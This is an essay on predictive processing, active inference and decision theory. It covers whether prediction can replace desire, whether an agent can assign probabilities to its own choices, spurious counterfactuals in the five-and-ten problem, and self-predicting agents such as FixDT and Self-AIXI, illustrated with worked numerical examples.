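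Clark's account also needs something to set the precisions. Junker and colleagues warn against supposing that the agent adjusts them as it sees fit, because that would explain one agent by putting another inside it. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, see promise in replies that start from the brain giving some predictions priority over others. This could happen automatically, without an inner agent. For example, low blood glucose might raise the precision of the prediction that one is eating. But the signal that assigns priority would then have much of the role people usually attribute to a drive.

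Another of Junker and colleagues' objections seems weaker. They ask how an agent with nothing but predictions could choose between two equally attractive options, like the donkey in the philosophical story that stands between two identical bales of hay. They consider the reply that random noise in the brain would settle the choice, but think this reply denies that the options were ever equal. Expected utility theory doesn't determine a choice between equal options either, and an agent of any design can choose at random.

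### The goal prior in planning models

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer gave the critics a different answer in 2022. They argued, as Junker and colleagues report, that some terms in the equations for expected free energy already play the role of desires in everyday psychology. The most obvious such term is the goal prior. Junker and colleagues agree that it works like a desire and examine how the standard planning models use it.

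These models have separate tables for the probability of each observation in a given state, the effect of each policy on the state, and the goal prior. Experience updates the first two tables. In Junker and colleagues' example, an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue but has only ever found blue. It learns to expect blue while its preference for red stays the same.

Suppose the agent's goal prior gives 0.9 to red and 0.1 to blue, and the agent finds a door to a room that it thinks has a one in five chance of being red. If it stays, it will certainly see blue, which has a surprise of 2.30 under the goal prior. Going through the door has an average surprise of 1.86, so the agent goes, even before we count the value of the information. Like the student, it tries without needing a false belief that it will probably succeed, since it still expects to see blue.

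Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive processing now includes two theories. In the older one, agents act to fulfil optimistic predictions and have no separate desires, whereas the planning theory gives them desires as well. A dieter in the older theory has to predict stubbornly that she will not eat the cake. In the planning theory, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose something else.

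Proponents still describe the goal prior as a belief. In a 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston wrote that an agent's preference for a course of action becomes a belief about what it expects to do and encounter. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for a probability distribution, and that a distribution's direction of fit depends on how the agent uses it. The planning agent compares possible futures with the goal prior and doesn't revise the prior to match what it sees. This reply therefore restores Hume's separation of belief and desire, with desire renamed "prior preference".

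A rule for learning preferences could undo the separation between the goal prior and the forecasts. In 2021, Sajid and colleagues proposed that the agent learn its goal prior by counting its observations, the same way it learns about its surroundings. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, concludes that it likes spaghetti, and eats it for the rest of its life. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles. People do come to like familiar things, but they can also dislike a dish after one bite. If the agent learns its goal prior from the same evidence and by the same rule as its forecasts, it ends up wanting whatever it expects. With a different rule, the theory needs an account of value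 that Bayes' rule does not supply.

### Active inference and the criteria of agency

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, accept the separation and write that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire. They cite the paper by Junker and colleagues when they discuss the debate. Friston is a co-author of the 2026 paper, so this is a notable change from the desert landscape view.

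Wilson and colleagues judge active inference by criteria from the philosopher Donald Davidson. An agent's actions should arise from its beliefs and desires, follow rationally from them, and be explained by them. Someone who turns on the light to get to the fridge meets all three criteria if she wants to eat and believes the fridge is in the kitchen. In an active inference model, an observer can reconstruct why the agent acted by reading its belief about the hidden state, its goal prior and the score of each policy.

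The model meets the criterion of rationality largely by definition. Wilson and colleagues say that an agent is guaranteed to be rational given its generative model, and they attribute any apparent irrationality to wrong beliefs, unusual preferences or mistaken assumptions in the model. Any agent that consistently optimised some score could be defended in the same way.

Their worked example instead measures empowerment, which is the most information that an agent's choice of action could convey about its next observation. The agent is in the T-shaped maze again, with cheese in one arm, a shock in the other and no way back out of either. At the start, both arms offer the same even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action. Going to the cue is a second action, which makes the empowerment log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After the cue, all three actions lead to different observations, so empowerment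 rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Inside an arm, the agent's actions don't affect what it observes, so empowerment is zero.

Wilson and colleagues interpret these figures as intermediate, high and low agency, but the figures describe places in a maze more than kinds of agent. An agent that reads the cue and enters the correct arm goes from high agency to none by getting the cheese it wanted. The measure also leaves out preferences, so an agent that cared about nothing would get the same scores in the same places if it had the same beliefs. Wilson and colleagues mention a version that includes preferences, but they say an agent that loves cheese would always score zero on it, because its preference leaves it only one choice. The example therefore shows how information gives an agent more control, but does not test whether the agent has desires.

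### Prediction or set point

If a prediction never changes in response to evidence, it may be clearer to call it a set point. In planning models, this changes very little, because the goal prior is used in the same way in the calculation, and we no longer have to say that an agent surrounded by blue believes it will see red. The main difference is that a set point is usually one value, whereas a goal prior also ranks the other values, so 19 degrees can be better than 15.

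The choice between "prediction" and "set point" matters more for the simpler models of movement, because in them the goal also biases the agent's estimate of its present state. Experiments could test whether people's perceptions of their own limbs shift toward the positions they are trying to reach. If they don't, "set point" would be the better term for these models too.

Friston's free energy principle does not settle the choice between the words "prediction" and "desire". Junker and colleagues distinguish two readings of it. If it describes a mechanism that every persisting system must contain, and that mechanism excludes desires, then desires do not exist. If it says only that such systems look as if they minimised free energy, the mechanism in people may well include desires.

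### Preferences that fit two sets of beliefs

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory also provides a formal argument that the line between belief and desire is less definite than Hume's followers suppose. In this theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied axioms in the 1960s, the value of "the room will be cold or mild" is the average of the values of cold and mild, weighted by their probabilities.

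Suppose Ann and Ben have the following beliefs and values for the room this evening.

| | Cold | Mild | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Ann's value | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben's probability | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Ben's value | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |

Ann thinks a mild room is more likely than a warm one, and Ben thinks the opposite, yet they rank all propositions about the temperature in the same order. Ann values "cold or mild" at −0.43 and Ben values it at −0.55, but both rank it between "cold" and "mild". Ann values "mild or warm" at 0.43 and Ben values it at 0.35, but both rank it between "mild" and "warm".

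We get Ben's figures by multiplying each of Ann's probabilities by 1 + v/2, where v is her value for that outcome, and dividing the value by the same factor. Probability times value is therefore the same for both. Any proposition worth v to Ann is worth v/(1 + v/2) to Ben. This increases with v, so their rankings always agree. Dividing the outcomes more finely, say by whether the window is open, doesn't help an observer tell Ann from Ben if we apply the same rule to each finer outcome.

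Dividing Ben's probabilities by Ann's gives 0.5, 1 and 1.5, which are Ann's values on a different scale. Her beliefs and desires therefore amount to two probability functions, her own and Ben's. If we swapped them, using Ben's function as the beliefs and the negatives of the inverse ratios (−2, −1 and −0.67) as the values, the preferences would be the same. So we can't tell from the preferences alone which function is the belief and which is part of the desire.

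This does not prove that a single state can be both a prediction and a desire, because each description still needs two functions. The result limits only what an observer can infer from preferences. If the room is warm on three evenings in ten, Ann's forecast is accurate and Ben's isn't. The ambiguity also depends on values having an upper or lower limit. Multiplying Ann's probabilities by 1 + v/2, for example, would give a negative probability to any outcome she valued below −2. If values had no limit in either direction, preferences would determine the probabilities uniquely.

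An observer could also try changing what Ann wants. Suppose she comes to value a mild room at 1.5 and both cold and warm at −1, while her evidence stays the same. Her old probabilities still fit her preferences. Given enough propositions to compare, Ben's probabilities no longer fit them, because every probability function that does makes cold and warm equally likely. But this identifies Ann's beliefs only if the observer assumes that they stayed the same when her desires changed, which is already at least part of the separation Hume described and the observer is trying to find.

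### Shared concepts and conflicting goals

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that expected utility theory separates beliefs and goals too sharply. He said that in practice agents express both in the same concepts, so changing the concepts changes both. Suppose someone wants a comfortable room and thinks of comfort as a matter of temperature. When she learns to think of it as temperature and humidity together, her belief that the room is comfortable changes, and so does her goal. Ngo finds active inference attractive because it offers an account of how beliefs and goals develop together.

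The argument gives good reason to doubt that an agent can learn new concepts and keep its goals exactly as they were, but it doesn't show that beliefs and goals have the same direction of fit. If the shopper and the detective both learned to distinguish salted from unsalted butter, they would still respond to a mistake in opposite ways.

Ngo objects that active inference leaves out conflict between an agent's own goals. He thinks the biggest obstacle to achieving a goal is often the agent's other goals, so any goal that can learn from experience should develop ways to compete with them. The usual way to combine conflicting predictions is to average them, weighted by precision. If two parts of an agent want the room at 18 and 22 degrees and have equal weight, the average is 20. But this rule rewards exaggeration, because the part that wants 22 can get it by reporting 26.

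Ngo also does not think that expected utility theory solves the problem by adding up the utilities of the parts. If two people each value cake in proportion to the amount they get, a weighted sum of their utilities is either highest when one of them gets all the cake or the same however they divide it. Giving all the cake to one person can still appeal to both in advance, if it goes to whoever is cheaper to supply and each has an equal chance of being the cheaper one. Ngo worries that each would have a reason to lie about the costs beforehand, and that the loser would have a reason to break the agreement afterwards.

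Ngo suggests treating an agent as a coalition of smaller agents with rules that reward honesty, though he calls the idea vague and tentative. The smaller agents would make forecasts by betting in a prediction market. They would choose plans by auction, because someone who expects a complicated plan to succeed can profit by predicting any piece of it, but someone who wants it to succeed has to control every piece. They would choose goals by voting, because no later observation could settle a bet on whether a goal was right. Ngo praises active inference for unifying beliefs and goals, but his own proposal handles them by different procedures. His reason for voting on goals is close to the reason Hume's followers give for keeping beliefs and goals separate.

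## Whether an agent can predict its own choice

A model that predicts everything an agent will observe also has to predict what the agent will do, because its actions affect its observations. Suppose the room will be warm this evening with probability 0.9 if the occupant turns on the heater and 0.1 if she doesn't. If she thinks the room will be warm with probability 0.66, she is committed to a probability of 0.7 that she will turn on the heater. If she refuses to assign a probability to turning on the heater, she can't assign a definite one to the room being warm, or to anything else that depends on the heater.

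Some philosophers think an agent has to refuse to assign probabilities to her own choice while she is deliberating about it. Wolfgang Spohn defended this view in 1977, and Isaac Levi later gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Its defenders allow other people to assign probabilities to her choice, and allow her to do so for choices she isn't yet deliberating about. Savage's decision theory does without probabilities for acts, but Jeffrey's uses them.

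### The betting argument

A common way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the odds at which she will bet on it. If she would pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. Spohn argued that this method fails when the event is one of her own acts.

Suppose an agent would give up 2 dollars to have red wine instead of white, and someone offers her a bet that she will drink white. If the bet costs a cent and pays a dollar, she declines, even though it returns a hundred times the stake, because she would have to give up the red to win 99 cents. If the bet costs 10 dollars and pays 13, she accepts it and drinks the white despite the much worse odds, because the 3 dollars she gains are worth more to her than having the red. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain, so it measures how strongly she prefers red, not how likely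 she is to drink it. In Levi's version, which uses fair betting rates, she would pay almost a dollar for a bet that pays a dollar if she drinks red and nothing for the same bet on white, so her rates become 1 for red and 0 for white.

The first step, that only the net gain matters, is correct if she is sure to do what she decides. If she picks up the wrong glass one time in ten, a bet that pays a dollar if she picks up the red one is worth only 90 cents to her when she decides on red, and the odds matter again. But her betting rate then measures how often she makes that mistake, not which glass she is leaning toward.

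The argument fails at the step from betting rates to probabilities. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek points out that he is highly confident he will fall asleep tonight, but that a bet paying him a million dollars for doing so would probably keep him awake. The bet interferes with what it was supposed to measure, but it doesn't follow that he assigned no probability to falling asleep before anyone offered the bet. Bets on one's own choices interfere in the same way.

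Another problem is that the argument doesn't depend on deliberation, so it would equally rule out a probability for what she will drink next Tuesday, which the thesis allows. The argument shows only that if a probability is by definition a readiness to bet, she has none for acts under her control. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* (2018), the philosophers Yang Liu and Huw Price accept the thesis for a definition of this kind, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, but add that a trivial extension of the model makes the thesis fail.

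### Arguments that don't rely on bets

Levi also argued that a rational agent who assigns probabilities to her options would have to be certain of choosing rationally. She would then regard only the best options as possible, so a principle of choice would have nothing to rule out. Hájek replies that a rational person can doubt her own rationality. Even if she is certain of it, she still has to work out which option is best, and the others remain possible for her until she does. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer immediately would not need to deliberate.

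Spohn also argues that probabilities for acts have no role in a decision, since the agent just picks the act she likes most. This is true of Savage's theory, but Hájek gives examples of theories that use such probabilities. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, for instance, the agent repeatedly raises the probability of the options that currently look better than average.

Suppose someone wants to avoid a colleague at lunch, and the colleague guesses correctly four times in five whether she will go to the café or the canteen. If she is 70 per cent likely to choose the café, the colleague will be at the café with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, so the canteen looks better. As she leans toward the canteen, its advantage shrinks, and her deliberation settles when both options have a probability of one half. She needs a probability for her own choice to work out where the colleague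 is likely to be.

Hájek also thinks it is natural to have such probabilities. Someone torn between job offers from two universities can reasonably think herself more likely to accept one if that university raises its offer by $10,000, even though she hasn't decided. She may also have better evidence than an onlooker, because she can notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. If these probabilities had to vanish when deliberation began and reappear when it ended, neither change would follow Bayes' rule.

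Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are ordinary. In their example, Miss Marple is 75 per cent sure that the butler did it until she finds new evidence at lunch. While she paces the garden thinking it over, it would be misleading to report her probability as 75 per cent, and she doesn't have a new one yet. The comparison is only partly convincing, because if she had to decide during the walk whether to lock the butler in his room, she would need some probability.

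Liu and Price's main argument is about how people answer questions about themselves. Someone who wonders whether she believes it will rain normally thinks about the weather instead of examining her own mind. In the same way, she answers what she will do by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a landlady who asks a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he expects to order toast today. While he is deciding, the second question only repeats the first.

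This defends a narrower thesis than the original. Liu and Price accept that the guest can learn what he will do by deliberating, that he can remember an earlier forecast, and that a phone in his pocket could predict his order. They exclude only a probability that he bases on evidence about himself while he is still deciding. Vavova likewise thinks Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. She describes it as the view that it is irrational, when deciding what to do, to take into account evidence about what one is likely to do.

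James Joyce, a decision theorist who thinks an agent can predict its own choice, agrees with those who deny it that it is always a fallacy to conclude that one should do something because one is likely to do it. Some unified models contain this fallacy. In Attias's planning method, a heater that was usually off stayed off because the agent's forecast of its own habits counted in favour of following them. A model can therefore include a probability for each act, as long as that probability doesn't count as a reason for the act.

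### The five-and-ten problem

An agent's prediction of its own choice causes more problems when the prediction is certain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses agents that are part of the world they reason about. Such an agent may know its own source code. If it also knows every logical consequence of what it knows, as standard Bayesian theory assumes, it knows what it will do.

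Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it is certain to take the ten, then taking the five has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 for the expected gain from taking the five.

An agent that uses proofs can make a worse mistake. Such an agent might search for a proof of any sentence of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x is larger than y. It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten if it doesn't. The problem arises with the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0", although one would expect the agent to find no such proof.

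1. If this sentence has a proof, the agent will find one, given enough time, and take the five.
2. It then gets 5, so the first half of the sentence is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, and the agent doesn't take the ten.
3. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own code.
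4. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a formal system can prove that a proof of some sentence would make it true, the system can prove the sentence itself. So the proof exists, and the agent takes the five.

Every step of the agent's reasoning is logically valid. But the agent needed to know what it would get if it took the ten, and the "if" of formal logic doesn't express that. Searching for longer doesn't help either, because the agent finds the bad proof only if it searches for long enough.

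Searching short proofs first can help. An agent that does this, and acts on the first proof that gives a value to both bills, takes the ten because the true values are very easy to prove. But if a more complicated program produces the same payoffs, the misleading proof can be shorter than the proof of the true values.

Another suggestion is that a real agent is never quite certain what it will do, so probabilities conditional on each action are defined. Demski and Garrabrant reply with an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5, and the right path is worth 10 to an undamaged agent but 0 to a damaged one. Because the agent goes right only when damaged, the expected value conditional on going right is 0, even though the agent would get 10 if it went right undamaged. It therefore goes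 left, and since it never goes right while undamaged, it never discovers the mistake.

The agent could instead occasionally try every action at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. This gives it real data about the ten-dollar bill. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* mentions a counterpart for proof-based agents called the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action it proves it won't take. A reliable proof system therefore can't contain such a proof.

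Exploration works only if the agent can't foresee when it will explore, and the results may not carry over to deliberate acts. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her character perfectly. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer couldn't have predicted it. The applicant might learn from this that stealing is worthwhile, but if she became someone who steals on purpose, she wouldn't get the job.

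*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* places the error in the inference, because the value of an option shouldn't depend on what the agent could infer from having chosen it. This is close to treating an act as an intervention from outside the model, which also solves a more common problem.

### Mistaking one's own act for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes an agent that learns by imitation. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The agent has an accurate model of the expert's behaviour but must choose a box without knowing where the prize is.

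The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random, say the left. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is on the left, because the expert would have opened the left box only if the prize was there. If it had picked the right box, it would have become equally certain that the prize was on the right.

The error can also build up gradually. Suppose the expert points to the correct box nine times in ten, and the agent imitates the pointing without opening anything. After pointing left once, the agent gives the left box a probability of 0.9 of being correct. It then points left again with probability 0.82, and if it does, its confidence rises to 0.988, even though it has learned nothing about the boxes. Ortega and colleagues connect this to language models, which can generate a false statement and then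 treat their own words as evidence that it is true.

Their remedy is to treat the agent's own acts as interventions. Compare the updated probability of a location θ after act a and outcome o under the two rules:

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The second rule drops the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way, so the agent learns from the effects of its act but not from the act itself. Before the box is open, the agent correctly assigns probability one half to the prize being on the left. If it opens the left box and finds a frog, it correctly infers that the prize is on the right.

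Control engineers avoid the problem of an agent predicting its own choice without noticing it, because their models treat actions as inputs and don't assign them probabilities. Planning by inference can bring the problem back, because it conditions on success in reaching a goal that the agent chose and has no evidence it will reach.

The remedy requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the intervention itself would rightly make the agent certain. An alternative is to correct the agent's model. The agent went wrong because its model attributed a random choice to someone who knew the answer. If the model had included the coin toss that produced this choice, ordinary conditioning would also have left the probability at one half.

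The difference matters because an agent's act is sometimes evidence. Suppose two robots run the same program in the same situation, and each must choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a robot treats its act as an intervention that gives no evidence about its twin's choice, defecting looks better whatever the twin does. If it conditions on its act, it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and these forecasts are correct. Decision theorists disagree about which calculation should guide the choice, but conditioning predicts correctly for both the boxes and the twins, provided that the agent's model of how it chooses is accurate.

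### Agents that have to infer what they are doing

In active inference, an agent infers its own plan, a sequence of actions called a policy, along with the state of the world. Both are hidden variables in its generative model. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent. An action-aware agent keeps a record of what it has done and only has to plan ahead. An action-unaware agent has no such record, so it infers from its observations which policy it has probably been following, and then whether to continue.

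For example, the thermometer shows "low" with probability 0.4 if the heater has been on and 0.8 if it has been off. If an agent starts with equal probabilities for the heating plan and the plan to leave the heater off, then seeing "low" lowers its probability for the heating plan to 1/3. But in active inference, a plan with a better expected free energy starts with a higher probability. If the heating plan starts at 0.7, the same reading lowers it only to 0.54.

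The agent's goal has therefore changed its belief about its own past. This belief can be correct, unlike the belief that a cold room is at 20 degrees. If the agent chooses the heating plan seven times in ten, 0.7 is the right prior, because the agent's preferences are good evidence of what it does.

The study compared the two kinds of agent in two simulated navigation tasks, in which they also had to learn how their surroundings worked. It reports that action-unaware agents can perform about as well as action-aware ones, despite what it calls a severe disadvantage. So an agent can do without a copy of its own commands, at least in small worlds where its observations clearly show how it has moved. The result is weaker evidence about deliberation, because the agent is uncertain about what it has already done as well as about what it will do.

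### Choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs

Abram Demski has described fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), developed with several colleagues, in which the agent's prediction is itself the choice. The agent starts with a function b rather than a single probability distribution. For any distribution p the agent might adopt, b(p) gives the probabilities that would be correct if it adopted p. The agent may settle only on a fixed point, where b(p) = p, so that believing p doesn't make p false. Among the fixed points, it picks the one with the highest expected utility.

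Suppose the heater responds directly to p, the agent's probability that the heater will be on, by coming on with probability 3p² − 2p³. This function has three fixed points, 0, 1/2 and 1, where the heater comes on with exactly the probability the agent assigns. An agent that wants a warm room adopts p = 1, and the heater then comes on, which makes the belief true.

The heater whose output depended on the predicted temperature had only one self-consistent prediction, 19⅓ degrees, so an agent had nothing to choose between. In FixDT, an agent has a choice when there are several predictions that would each come true if the agent adopted it. The agent doesn't have to hold a prediction against the evidence, as the active inference agent did with its prediction of 20 degrees, and its goal is specified separately, in the utility function.

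Some situations have no fixed point. If a heater comes on exactly when the agent's probability that it will is below one half, every probability is wrong. Demski therefore requires b to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point under standard conditions. If the heater's response were continuous but very steep, the fixed point would be close to one half. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) raises the related possibility that an outside observer may not always be able to predict what an agent will do, even with full information about her and even if she doesn't choose at random.

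Demski's own main doubt is whether an agent could learn the function b. If the agent adopts a probability of 0.9, the heater comes on about 97 per cent of the time, so experience pushes its estimate toward the fixed point at 1. If it adopts 0.51, the heater comes on 51.5 per cent of the time, so experience pushes the estimate away from the fixed point at 1/2. The agent can learn fixed points like the one at 1, but perhaps not ones like the one at 1/2.

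The agent can also get stuck at a bad fixed point. If it wrongly believes that the heater never comes on, it adopts p = 0, the heater stays off, and each night's evidence confirms the belief. The agent that always took the left path was stuck in the same way. Demski considers an idea from active inference, which is to build the heater so that it shifts the agent's probabilities toward success before acting on them. This makes good outcomes easier to learn, but the larger the shift, the more the heater determines the choice in place of the agent. If the agent shifts its own reported probabilities instead, they are no longer accurate, and anyone who knows about the bias can correct for it.

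### Universal agents that predict themselves

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans for the highest expected reward. No computer could run it exactly. AIXI is not part of the environments it considers. It assumes that each of its later choices will be the best one available, so it doesn't predict its own acts.

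In 2023, Catt and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI, a version of AIXI that is uncertain about its own policy. It assigns a probability to each of many policies and updates these according to how well each policy predicted its past actions. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that predicting its own actions replaces AIXI's search through all future sequences of actions. Self-AIXI evaluates each possible next action assuming it will then behave as it predicts, and takes the best one.

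Suppose the agent in the T-shaped maze gains 1 for entering the correct arm and loses 1 for entering the wrong one, and expects to pick an arm at random even after seeing the cue. The cue then seems worthless. If the agent visits the cue anyway, it will enter the correct arm, since that is now the best next action. After enough visits in which it does better than it predicted, it may expect to use the cue correctly nine times in ten, which makes a visit worth 0.8. But if visiting the cue carried a small penalty, the agent might never start. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* notes that Self-AIXI still has to explore enough to learn about its environment. The example suggests that it may also have to explore to learn how it will act.

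An agent of this kind can predict its own later choices, as the sophisticated Ulysses did. It chooses its present act and predicts its later ones, a distinction even Levi and Spohn could accept.

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's as time goes to infinity, provided that its predictions of its own actions become accurate. This requires its actual policy to be among those it considers, a condition called a grain of truth. The condition is hard to meet because an agent that reasons about a class of policies is usually more complex than any policy in the class. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) meets it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The device answers randomly when any definite answer would make itself false,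 much as a probability near one half avoided the contradiction for the contrary heater.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI still keeps two separate mixtures, one over policies and one over environments. It models itself, but not as part of the world, so it can't infer from its own act what a twin will do. The paper's embedded agents can, because they use a single mixture for both. But they also depend on an accurate self-model in a way that Self-AIXI doesn't, because a false account of why they acted would also distort their beliefs about everything connected with the act, as it did for the imitator with the two boxes.
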